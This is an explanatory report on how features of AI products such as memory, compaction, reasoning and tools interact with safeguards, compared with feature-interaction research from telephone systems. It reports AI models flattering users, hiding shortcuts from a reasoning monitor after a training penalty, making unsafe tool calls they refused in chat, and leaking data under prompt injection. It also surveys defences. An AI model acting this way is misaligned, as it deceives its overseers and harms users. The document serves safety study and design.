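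Claude's app had safeguards that the API lacked. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that directs people with questions about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. The app's system prompt also includes instructions on political neutrality. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, changes to that prompt don't apply to the API. Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. An outside tester therefore can't fully recreate the app through the API.

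Both sides could be right. A banner appears beside an answer and doesn't correct it, so Claude could give the same wrong deadline in the app and through the API. Comparing only the text would show no difference, even though the app's users would also have a link to a better source. Someone would have to record everything on the screen to measure how much the banner helps.

Anthropic's own tests checked whether its models searched the web and followed its usage policy, not whether their answers were correct. In April it reported that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 questions about the midterms. In another test, which mixed harmful election requests with legitimate ones, the two models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. A model could do well on both tests and still give the wrong registration deadline.

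Research on other subjects shows that results from the API and the app can differ, but not always in the direction Anthropic suggested. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their apps. The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Copying the apps' known system prompts and varying the reasoning settings didn't reliably remove the gap. However, the researchers turned off web search for ChatGPT and Claude, and search may matter more than anything else for questions about current voting rules.

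Whether a model behaves worse through the API or in the chat product can also change from one model to the next. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 long conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. The results from one API model also reversed within two months, although its name stayed the same. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, found that several differences between the API and ChatGPT also reversed when the underlying model changed. So even if the nonprofit's comparison is sound for the version of Claude it tested, it may be wrong for the next version.

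Other companies also put election safeguards in the app. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now includes registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works. A tester who used only OpenAI's API would probably miss this safeguard.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI mainly lacked a way to measure sycophancy and a rule for acting on doubts about a model before release. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also planned to give expert testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

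Either a sycophancy test or a rule to take the experts' doubts seriously might have stopped the April update. It is harder to tell whether the new process worked. Testing ChatGPT itself, Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behaviour in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. The model had also changed, so the improvement may have come from training rather than the new process.

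Anthropic already measured coding quality, but its tests were too narrow or ran in the wrong conditions. It promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code that customers use. That would have only partly helped them catch the reasoning fault, because the display change hid it in most command-line sessions of that version too.

Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tried this on the changes that caused the fault, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the fault, so that model might not have been available in time.

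For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic will use gradual releases and waiting periods. These give rare conditions, such as an idle session, more time to occur before everyone is affected. They help only if the developer measures what could go wrong. OpenAI had also exposed a small group first, in an A/B test, and took the results as a reason to go ahead.

Anthropic will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep removing lines to see what each one does. Removing one line at a time can reveal two lines that do harm only together, because taking out either one restores the score. But if each line alone is enough to cause the same harm, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both look harmless.

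In response to the election reports, Anthropic said it had updated Claude's instructions on Claude.ai to handle requests for voting advice better. Those updates don't reach the API, so app users may get better answers while outside testers using the API see no improvement.

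## How can these interactions be classified?

Telephone engineers sorted feature interactions by the users and equipment involved, by cause, and by the level of the system at which they emerge. Sorting by cause works best for AI systems, because knowing the cause helps engineers decide where to test and which repair to try. But nobody can write a full specification for the parts of a trained model, so causes are harder to establish than in telephony. Some measured interactions have no known cause.

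### The telephone schemes

Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, collected examples of telephone interactions and sorted them by cause, reasoning that problems with the same cause may have the same solution. "IN" stands for intelligent network, a standard way of adding services to telephone exchanges. The longer version of the benchmark, *A feature interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, uses two independent schemes, one based on causes and the other with five classes based on the users and components involved.

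| Who and what is involved | Telephone example |
|---|---|
| One user, one component | Call waiting and call forwarding when busy both claim a subscriber's second call |
| One user, several components | A traveller reaches her voice mail through a credit card service, and both services respond to the "#" key |
| Several users, one component | Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol, all on one exchange |
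| Several users, several components | One exchange screens A's outgoing calls to C, while another forwards B's calls to C |
| A customer and the operator's own systems | Billing software has to decide who pays for the second half of a forwarded call |

These classes show where to look for a conflict, but not how to resolve it. In the third example, Zave points out that the right behaviour depends on why people forward their calls. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, her calls should follow Bob to Carol's phone. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is away, they shouldn't, because Carol is Bob's secretary and Alice would miss the calls.

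The scheme that classifies interactions by cause is closer to a guide for repairs. In *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, Bredereke (2002) lists the scheme's three main causes: broken assumptions, limits on what the network supports, and problems that come with any distributed system.

In Bredereke's example of a broken assumption, parents block certain numbers on the family phone, but their child forwards the phone to a blocked number and then calls home. The blocking feature relies on the assumption that callers reach the number they dial, which forwarding makes false. Applying the features in the opposite order creates a different problem. If someone who had blocked long-distance calls forwarded his phone to a friend in another town, the exchange would block all his incoming calls. Bredereke's solution is to redefine "the called user" for every feature that relies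 on the idea.

The "#" key illustrates a limit of the network. A telephone has only twelve buttons, a hook switch and a few tones, so features must share signals. The credit card service treats "#" as a request to start another call, while the voice mail service treats it as the start of a login. One card company solved this by requiring customers to hold the key down for two seconds, in effect creating a new signal.

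One of Zave's examples fits the third cause. Alice and Bob each switch on a feature that waits until both their phones are free and then connects them. When the phones become free, both copies of the feature start at about the same time and interfere with each other. Both fail, wait equally long and try again, so they can keep failing even though both phones are free between attempts.

Keck and Kuehn (1998), in *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, reviewed a decade of research and sorted interactions by the level at which they emerge. Some are already present in the requirements. For example, call waiting and call forwarding when busy are both supposed to handle the same call. Others emerge when features compete for a resource, as the two services do for the "#" key. Keck and Kuehn used this variety to explain why no single method could deal with the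 whole problem. Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, had also found only partial solutions.

In *‘Feature’ Interactions Outside a Telecom Domain*, Blair, Blair and colleagues (2001) favour a simpler division into features with incompatible requirements and features that behave differently when others are present, and apply it to software outside telecoms. On a mobile device, for example, a power manager signals applications to stop using the network so that its hardware can sleep. A bandwidth manager then detects the unused capacity and prompts the applications to use it.

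### Four causes in AI systems

Three of the causes on Zave's list have clear counterparts in AI products. A feature can break an assumption that a safeguard relies on, compete with the safeguard for a shared resource such as the context window, or serve a conflicting goal. A feature can also move behaviour into a channel that the safeguard doesn't read. In Zave's telephone example of this, call blocking stops an unwelcome caller from ringing the phone, but the unanswered call activates voice mail, so the caller leaves a message instead.

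The researchers who measured the AI interactions didn't sort them this way, so every cause in the table is an interpretation of their results.

| Feature or change, and safeguard | Measured effect | Likely cause | Support for that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking unfinished answers; guard trained on complete ones | False alarms rose from 6.7% to 36.8% (Li and colleagues) | Broken assumption | Good: a guard trained on unfinished text raised few false alarms |
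| Retrieved documents; guard models | Guards changed 10.9% of their verdicts on harmful questions (She and colleagues) | Broken assumption | Fair: even irrelevant documents changed verdicts |
| Compaction; rules given during a session | Violations rose from 0% to 30% (Chen) | Shared resource | Good: putting the rules back ended the violations |
| Growing memory; protection of passwords | GPT-5.4's violations reached 30% on one platform (Al-Tawaha and colleagues) | Shared resource | Doubtful: the added text may also have made handling passwords seem routine |
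| Tools for examining images; refusals | Failures to refuse rose from about 32% to 38% (Takehi and colleagues) | Shared resource | Doubtful: repeating the request helped only a little |
| Tools that take actions; refusals | Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat (Gupta and colleagues) | Unread channel | Doubtful: the format of tool descriptions also weakens refusals |
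| Penalty for admitting to shortcuts; monitor that reads reasoning | The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google) | Unread channel | Good: mentions stayed steady when the model's thoughts were hidden |
| Notes from earlier chores; instruction to be careful | Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions rose from 0.5% to 80.1% (Liang and colleagues) | Conflicting goals | Doubtful: the model may simply have misjudged where the permission applied |
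| Reasoning; refusals | Qwen3's unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.2 points (Latif and colleagues) | Unknown | None |
| Reasoning; resistance to prompt injection | Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded less often in coding and more often in computer use (Anthropic) | Unknown | None |

Almost every row would count as a broken assumption if the term were defined loosely enough. A rule typed into a conversation depends on staying in the context window, and refusal training may depend on harm taking the form of text. The class is informative only if someone can name the assumption and restore it to see whether the safeguard recovers.

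A repair can therefore test the cause, as it did when Chen restored the missing rules after compaction. For tools that take actions, the likely causes suggest different repairs. If refusals don't reach the tool channel, making the model judge the request in writing before it acts should help. If the format is the cause, describing the tools in plain text should help.

Pan and colleagues tried both repairs in their SafeKeep tests. Asking for a written judgement first accounted for 21 points of the rise in refusals, and switching the tool descriptions to plain text accounted for another 26. Both causes therefore seem to contribute, so a developer who stopped after finding one would have missed the other.

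The two rows about tools also show why sorting by feature would be misleading. With image tools, the harm appears in the written answer, so a check on tool calls would not catch it. Such a check could help with tools that move money or open patient records.

The GPT-4o update is a better example of conflicting goals than any in the table, since OpenAI suspected that the reward for users' thumbs-up ratings had worked against its main reward signal. But OpenAI didn't publish measurements with and without each change, so there is no measured effect to report.

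The scheme for users and components works less well for language models. A telephone engineer can usually tell which exchange runs a feature, but a language model's refusals and skill with tools depend on the same weights, so many different interactions would count as "one component". Counting users is more helpful. Most of the experiments involved a single user, but in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated clinic, an assistant with shared memory could answer one patient with details from another's records, which a test with only one patient would not reveal.

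### Why trained models are harder to classify

According to a seminar summary from Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, the telephone research rests on assumptions that hold only for telecommunication systems. Telephone engineers could at least aim for a complete written description of each feature. Bredereke argues that if the requirements fully describe how every feature behaves, then every interaction is already implicit in them, though finding it may take enormous effort.

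A trained model comes with no such description. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Christian Kästner, Eunsuk Kang and Sven Apel explain what this means for systems built from several models. Their main example, which they take from a 2017 study by Besmira Nushi and colleagues, is a system that writes captions for photographs in three steps:

1. A detector looks for 1,000 kinds of object and gives each a confidence score.
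2. A language model writes 500 plausible sentences using the names of the detected objects, without seeing the picture.
3. A ranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

For one picture, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence, the language model had accepted an odd sentence about it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Each model made a poor choice, but each is also expected to tolerate some of the others' mistakes. Nobody had specified how much, so there is no clear way to assign blame.

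Correcting one part can even make the result worse. The system's caption for a picture of a teddy bear mentioned a computer that wasn't there. When the researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the new caption described "a person wearing glasses" holding the bear, but there was no person in the picture either. Kästner and his co-authors suspect that the glasses had more weight in the corrected list, and that the language model scored a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

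They contrast this with software that computes taxes. One part works out a person's income, another works out the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each output is either right or wrong for the input it received, so an engineer can trace an error to one part. Correcting that part may expose a mistake that already existed elsewhere.

Developers usually describe a model by how often it is right, and these figures don't combine as neatly as specifications do. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a guard model, tested separately, catches 90 of them. If both miss the same 10, all 10 get through, but if the guard misses a different 10, none do. The two accuracy figures are the same in either case, so only a test of the whole system can show how many harmful requests get through.

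Corrections to safeguards in AI products can have the same problem. For example, Cerruti and colleagues' instruction to record only properly granted permissions led the model to write more malformed updates in cybersecurity. The repair test described above can therefore mislead, because a repair may fail by disturbing something else even when the suspected cause is right.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* describes some continuity with ordinary software, where most specifications are informal or incomplete in practice and even good ones miss some interactions. For example, two plugins for the blogging software WordPress each replace certain text in a post. One replaces "[:weather:]" with the weather, and the other turns typed smileys into pictures. Because "[:weather:]" ends in the characters for a smiley, the smiley plugin garbles the command if it runs first. Each plugin works as described,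 and nobody could write a better description of either without knowing about the other.

The difference is therefore one of degree, and it varies within a single AI product. A program that blocks every command to delete email has a precise specification. A guard model has a written policy and a measured error rate, but a trained refusal has only a general aim and some test results. The closer a safeguard is to ordinary code, the more confidently a developer can identify which assumption a new feature broke. Kästner and his co-authors suggest recording at least the goals of each model and the assumptions behind its training data. Developers could then check new features against these records.

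### When safeguards interfere with each other

Research on interactions between safeguards is older than current AI products and mostly concerns *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into categories. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how defences for such models affect risks they were not meant to address. For example, *adversarial training*, which teaches a model to withstand inputs altered to fool it, also makes it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This could reveal that the person has a certain illness.

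Duddu and colleagues propose that two properties of models explain many of these side effects. The first is *overfitting*, which they measure as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The other is *memorisation*, which they measure for one record at a time:

memorisation = chance of a correct label when the record is in the training data − chance when it is left out

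Defences can be classified by whether they increase, reduce or depend on memorisation, which helps to predict their side effects. A record's memorisation score is the difference between how often a model labels it correctly after training on it and how often it does so otherwise. An unusual record labelled correctly 95% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second has a score of 0.75. *Watermarking* adds odd records to the training data so that a developer can later prove ownership of a stolen model, and it works only if the model memorises those records. *Differential privacy* adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, which works against the memorisation that watermarking needs.

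The researchers then used their framework to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments confirmed both. Successful predictions are better evidence for a classification than a good fit with known cases, but there were only two, and the researchers chose them.

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) examined which defences work together. An existing rule of thumb allowed two defences to be combined if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). The researchers found that this rule fails because a later defence may overwrite the changes an earlier one made, or protect against a weakness that the earlier one relies on. For example, many watermarks are a harmless kind of *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model respond in a set way. Adversarial training weakens backdoors, so it can erase the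 watermark even though the two defences act at different stages. The outcome also depends on the settings, since a watermark can survive if it uses larger alterations than the training covers.

Their method, Def\Con, checks for both problems without running an experiment.

| Combinations tested | Old rule | Def\Con |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from earlier research | 40% | 90% |
| 30 that nobody had tested | 36% | 86% |

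The figures are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to combinations that work and combinations that don't. Guessing would score about 50%, and the old rule scored lower than that. The 30 new combinations are the stronger evidence for Def\Con, because the researchers designed it after studying the earlier work. All the tests used classifiers, so the scores may not apply to chat assistants.

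Google's accidental penalty suggests a gap in the method. The penalty acted during training and the monitor reads reasoning afterwards, so the old rule would have allowed the combination. Def\Con's two checks would probably have allowed it too, because both test whether a later defence damages an earlier one. At Google, the earlier safeguard removed evidence that the later one needed. Claude Code's approval step has a similar trade-off, since withholding tool results from its guard model also withholds facts the guard may need. Developers of AI products would need a third check for whether one safeguard removes information that another needs to read.

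Measuring such effects used to require combining tools from several sources. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, reviewed 11 software libraries for testing defences and found none that could measure side effects across different kinds of risk. Their library covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. Each defence uses a standard interface, so a tester can apply a defence against one risk and measure how it affects another. The researchers first built the library for images and tables, then added a language model with 3 billion parameters without changing the existing defences. But they used that model to classify text, and the library doesn't yet cover refusals, tool calls or memory, where most of the interactions in AI products arise.

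### Using causes to decide what to test

Cameron and colleagues meant their collection to help engineers find new interactions as well as describe old ones. Developers of AI products can use the four causes the same way by turning them into questions about each new feature. Suppose a company lets its assistant carry out long tasks overnight. An approval step requires someone to respond, so testers should check what the assistant does when nobody replies. A night's work may fill the context window, so they should also check whether the user's instructions survive compaction. If the assistant saves its results to files, a guard that scans only chat messages will miss them. And if the assistant is supposed to finish by morning, that goal may conflict with an instruction to wait for permission.

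Each question leads to a matched comparison between the feature and one safeguard, which is far less work than testing every combination. The same questions would have pointed developers to some failures they missed. For example, asking whether thumbs-up ratings reward anything the main signal discourages would have given OpenAI a reason to test GPT-4o for flattery, although this is much easier to see in hindsight.

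The causes are less useful for predicting test results. Neither row about reasoning has a known cause, so developers have to measure the effect of reasoning separately for each model and kind of work.

The table contains only what researchers chose to measure, so the number of rows for each cause doesn't show how common that cause is. It has no example of the telephone problem in which two features act at the same moment and block each other, but AI products have other timing problems. For example, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra can respond too late to stop a harmful action. A feature that lets the model act faster, or run several tools at once, could allow more such actions to finish before the monitor responds.

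## How can interactions be found or prevented without trying every combination?

Developers can screen for the features most likely to interact, prove that certain conflicts can't occur, or have software resolve conflicts while the system runs. They can also forbid a risky combination. Telephone engineers tried all these methods, and researchers are now adapting them to AI agents. The methods work much better for actions that ordinary software can check, such as sending an email, than for a trained model's judgement.

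### Screening for likely conflicts

A product with 20 features has 190 pairs of features, and studying each pair closely takes a lot of time and money. Many telephone researchers therefore started with *filtering*, a cheap check that discards pairs unlikely to interact so that engineers can concentrate on the rest. Calder and colleagues found more agreement about filtering than about other software engineering techniques. Of the 18 techniques they list, seven work partly or wholly as filters. One European project developed a process in which engineers filter the pairs, look for interactions among those that remain, and then work out solutions. Many researchers accepted that automated tools could only guide a thorough analysis by people.

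An AI developer could filter tools by what they read and where they send data. Suppose an assistant has 20 tools, of which four read private data and three others send messages outside the company. A leak needs one tool of each type, so only 12 of the 190 pairs need close study.

A filter's mistakes are hard to notice because nobody examines the pairs it discards. This filter would miss the agents in Liang and colleagues' tests that remembered a permission to skip checks, since those agents did harm without leaking anything. It would also miss the effect of tool descriptions on refusals. A developer would need other filters for those problems, such as questions based on the causes of known interactions.

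### Proving that two features conflict

Formal methods replace the software with a precise mathematical description that a program can check. One common approach describes both how each feature behaves and what it should achieve. Two features interact if all three of these statements are true:

- The base system with feature 1 satisfies property 1.
- The base system with feature 2 satisfies property 2.
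- The base system with both features fails to satisfy at least one of the two properties.

In the telephone example of screening and forwarding, property 1 is that no call from A reaches C, and property 2 is that every call to B reaches C while B is busy. Each feature satisfies its own property when the other is absent. But if A calls B while B is busy, property 2 requires the call to reach C and property 1 forbids it, so no program could satisfy both. The check reveals this conflict, but people still have to decide which property to weaken. For example, engineers could forward calls to C unless the caller has blocked C.

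Other formal methods look for general faults, such as two features that wait for each other forever. Calder and colleagues suggest that these methods may be better at finding conflicts nobody predicted, because they don't require someone to write down the right property first.

The number of possibilities limits both approaches. If a phone can be in any of ten states, four phones have 10,000 combined states and eight have 100 million. Only a few of the methods in the review could check every possibility, and many examined a selection. A proof also applies only to the description, which may differ from the real system. Engineers still benefited from writing the description, because they had to state assumptions they had left vague.

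Nobody can write such a description of a language model, but developers can describe the tools around it and the rules for using them.

### From a hazard to an enforceable rule

To decide which rules an agent needs, Doshi and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method from fields such as aviation. STPA looks for hazards in the way parts of a system work together as well as in the failure of a single part. For their calendar assistant, which revealed a medical appointment to the user's colleagues, the analysis has five steps:

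1. List the people affected, including the user and the other people at each meeting.
2. Ask what each of them values, and what losing it would mean. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information.
3. Work out what the assistant could do to cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
4. Decide which losses are important enough to prevent, and write requirements for them.
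5. Turn each requirement into a rule that software can check.

The last step produces these two rules:

| Requirement | Rule that software can check |
|---|---|
| Emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user authorises it | An event's details are private to people who aren't attending it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
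| The assistant must promptly tell attendees about a change | One email to every attendee must directly follow each use of the tool that changes events |

Someone has to judge what counts as "private" or "prompt" under the requirements. The rules refer only to labels, recipients and the order of tool calls. Under these rules, the assistant could tell a colleague that a meeting had moved to 3 p.m., but it couldn't mention the medical appointment that caused the change.

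Doshi and colleagues want a program outside the model to intercept every tool call and apply the rules. It would block some sequences of calls, require others, and allow safe ones, asking the user only about ambiguous or high-stakes actions. This should reduce routine requests for approval.

The rules can also interact with each other. One cautious option in the paper blocks all emails after the assistant has listed the user's events. If the assistant needs that list to find a clash, it then can't send the notices that the other rule requires. Doshi and colleagues also suggest less restrictive options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes an email, or allowing only approved templates.

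To check their approach, they described the tools, messages and labels in a modelling language called Alloy, whose analyser examined every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included, and the assistant could still move a meeting and notify the participants. The researchers didn't have to predict what a language model would do, because the analyser looked for any sequence that could cause a leak.

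This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and still allow useful work, but weaker evidence that they would protect a real product, because Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement program. The analyser could also miss a leak that takes more steps than its limit allows.

The rules depend heavily on accurate labels. Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool with what it can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A tool could also label data "unsure", in which case the software would ask the user. Tracking the labels is harder once the data enter the model's context window, because anything there can influence whatever the model writes next. The software will block harmless emails if it treats all later text as private, but it may miss a leak if it tries to work out which data influenced each email.

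### Resolving conflicts during operation

Checks made before release work only if someone knows which features the system will contain. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) explains that telephone companies could no longer be sure of this after governments opened the market to competition. Companies supplied features without sharing their code, and an operator might first encounter a new feature when it was already running. AI developers have the same problem when users connect an assistant to other companies' tools.

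One answer was a *feature manager*, a program that watches calls and controls how features respond. In a version by Dave Marples and Evan Magill, the manager treats it as an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. It tries out the possible responses, undoes them, and commits to one according to a list of priorities. Reiff-Marganiec added rules that discard undesirable outcomes and choose the best of the rest, for example by favouring outcomes that satisfy the most features.

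A telephone exchange can undo a decision about where to route a call, but an AI agent can't unsend an email. A manager for AI tools would therefore have to predict an action's effects or try it in a simulation before allowing it.

Fixed priorities can also produce the wrong result. Calder and colleagues describe a car that unlocks its doors after a collision so that passengers can escape and paramedics can reach them. A thief can exploit this by hitting the front of a parked car. Giving the crash feature priority over the locks makes sense on the road but not when the car is parked and empty, so the manager has to take the car's situation into account as well as which two features conflict.

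Many telephone systems resolved conflicts by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defend this choice because a lost call does little harm and a cleverer solution might confuse the callers. Stopping an AI agent can do more harm, because the agent may have worked for hours or completed only half of a change. If the calendar assistant stops after moving a meeting but before sending the emails, people will turn up at the wrong time.

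Another approach is to design the system so that features can combine only in certain ways. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave did this in Distributed Feature Composition (DFC). Each feature is a separate module, and a call passes through a chain of them in a set order. A module can act on the call or pass it along without any information about which other modules are present. Designers can therefore add a feature without rewriting the others, though they still have to choose its place in the chain. DFC doesn't eliminate interactions. In *About Feature Interaction*, Zave regards them as a by-product of building features separately and explains how DFC manages five classes of them.

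Some AI researchers also restrict how features can combine. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses "permission laundering", in which an agent passes the permission check for each tool but still causes harm. For example, an agent allowed to read a confidential document, summarise text and send messages could send a summary of the document to an outsider.

Their solution attaches to each piece of data a list of the places it may go. When a tool combines two pieces, the result may go only to places that appear on both lists:

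destinations of the result = destinations of the first piece ∩ destinations of the second

Suppose a confidential report may go only to a company folder or a colleague, while a public web page may also go to an outside address. A summary that draws on both may go only to the folder or the colleague. At each step, a tool's output may go only where all of its inputs may go. The list of permitted destinations therefore never grows, however many tools handle the data, so developers don't need to analyse every chain of tools in advance.

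ChainCaps runs in a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, so developers don't have to change either. Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to data movements the proxy can see, and they assume the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Their method covers explicit flows, in which data pass from one tool to another. It may miss a leak through a decision, as when an agent cancels a public event because of a confidential merger and outsiders guess the reason.

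An even simpler restriction is to hide a dangerous tool from the model, which then can't call it. But software still has to decide which tools to hide, and Iyer and Babu (2026) point out in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* that it relies on what each tool's description declares about its effects and risks. A false description, whether deliberate or mistaken, could therefore defeat the safeguard. For example, if a developer labels a tool "read-only" and a later update lets it write files, the software will keep offering it when it should be hidden.

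### How well did the telephone methods work?

Calder and colleagues found too little published evidence to judge the methods. Only four of the 18 software engineering techniques they list had been tried at industrial scale, including DFC. They knew of only two industrial implementations of methods that work during operation. Formal methods had about four times as many publications as methods that work during operation, but most of the experiments were small and tested interactions that researchers already knew about. This is a serious weakness because formal methods are mainly meant to find unknown interactions.

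Research on finding interactions may have achieved more than the record suggests. In two contests, researchers' methods found interactions that nobody had expected. Telephone companies also had commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, so they may have used some of this research without reporting it. Calder and colleagues concluded that the problem remained unsolved but that engineers understood it much better.

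The methods that needed the least information about features were the hardest to build. A manager that receives only the messages two features send has little basis for choosing between them. One compromise was to record how each feature behaved by itself and give the manager those records. This worked even for old systems without documentation, which makes it attractive for trained models. But a model's behaviour in isolation can be a poor guide to its behaviour in combination, as the gap between refusals in chat and refusals with tools shows.

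### Measuring combinations of three capabilities

Some harms need more than two features, so testing features in pairs would miss them. *Unsafe Only in Combination* (2026) considers an agent that can read untrusted messages, query a private database and send data out. Each ability is useful by itself, but when the agent has all three, an instruction hidden in a message can make it send private records to a stranger.

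The researchers convert existing security tests into matched variants that differ in which capabilities the agent has. This lets them estimate how much of the risk is *superadditive*, meaning greater than the parts would suggest. In an invented example, an agent can have access to private data, untrusted messages and a way to send data, which gives eight variants. Testers run each variant 100 times and find no harm when the agent has none of the capabilities or only one. Untrusted messages with a way to send data cause 3 harmful outcomes, private data with a way to send it causes 1, and private data with untrusted messages causes none. With all three capabilities, the agent does harm 28 times. The pairs account for 4 of those cases, so the other 24 are due to the three-way combination.

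The researchers also built a defence, CAPSPLIT-IB. It represents each dangerous combination of capabilities as a single link joining all of them, weighted by risk. When a tool call would be unsafe, it looks for the least disruptive change that would make the call safe. This could preserve more useful work than blocking every call that involves private data.

Across three sets of tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.03% with no defence to 1.18% with CAPSPLIT-IB. Agents using CAPSPLIT-IB also did better on tasks that depended on context than agents with defences that track data flows. The percentages measure resistance to deliberate attacks, not mistakes in ordinary use. If an attacker made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1.18% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 70%.

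A three-way test also requires someone to suspect the right three capabilities. A product with 20 capabilities has 1,140 sets of three, so developers would still need a way to choose which sets to test.

### Forbidding a combination

The simplest way to prevent an interaction is to keep the features apart. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent could browse the web, run code and read data from connected apps, but OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives safety as the reason. A prompt injection on a web page might have made the agent reveal what ChatGPT remembered about the user. OpenAI added that it might revisit the decision.

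The company's own tests may explain why it didn't rely on training alone. In the visual browser, the model resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, resisted 80% and 75% respectively when it used the o3 model. These figures exclude other safeguards, such as filters and requests for confirmation. If the software never loads the user's memories, the agent can't leak them, even if it misjudges a web page.

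This removed only one source of private data. The agent could still read email and files through connected apps, or use websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledged that the agent's overall risk was higher because it had more tools and would reach more users. It advised people to disconnect apps that a task didn't need, which left users to do some of the work of separating features. OpenAI also restricted the agent's terminal, where it ran code, to downloading images and certain datasets, which closed one route for data to leave.

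OpenAI has since withdrawn the product. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) includes memory in an outsider's reconstruction of how that product works.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give clearer evidence about another product, "dots", which are always-on agents launched on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can use connected apps. A month later, OpenAI announced that users could text their dots, which would have the same memory and plugins as in the app. So OpenAI now offers agents that combine memory with the ability to act, much like the combination it ruled out in 2025. OpenAI didn't say in these announcements why it now considers this acceptable. Better resistance to prompt injection, closer monitoring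 or stronger demand may have played a part.

OpenAI still separates some features, but in narrower ways. By default, a temporary chat in ChatGPT uses no memories, custom instructions or plugins. Users can include them, but only before the conversation begins. A project can also have its own memory, which ChatGPT doesn't use in chats outside the project. Separate memory could stop a permission given during a minor chore from affecting unrelated work, if the user keeps the two in separate projects.

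Some of these separations depend on people as well as software. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, improved memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. An administrator can make it available, but staff should then not enter patients' health information while using it. Unlike the default setting, this instruction fails if one employee forgets it.

### What these rules cost

Forbidding a combination of features also removes its benefits. ChatGPT's memory can improve a web search, for example by adding a person's dietary preferences to a search for restaurants. A rule that kept all remembered information out of web requests would protect privacy, but the user would have to repeat those preferences every time. A narrower rule could allow dietary preferences and block medical records, but someone would have to label each memory correctly, and a preference for gluten-free food can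 itself reveal a medical condition.

Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy and usefulness in exchange for stronger guarantees. They also recommend agents with a narrow purpose, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an assistant that can do anything. This approach is reasonable for a company's calendar assistant, but it would rule out much of what people want from a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

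Agents can complete tasks by doing something unsafe, so Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, in *The Verifier Tax*, count safe successes separately from all successes when they study the effect of blocking unsafe actions. In an invented example, an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of them. When unsafe actions are blocked, it completes 55 tasks and breaks no rules. The overall success rate falls from 70% to 55%, but the safe success rate rises from 50% to 55%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate might remove a safeguard that had increased the number of tasks completed safely.

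### Why actions are easier to check than judgement

A program can check whether an agent called the email tool, which address it used, and whether the user had approved the message. These checks don't depend on how the model understood the request, so developers can test the program by itself and, for simple rules, prove that it blocks every forbidden call. The proof still holds after developers add memory or reasoning to the model, as long as every call goes through the program and the labels it relies on remain accurate.

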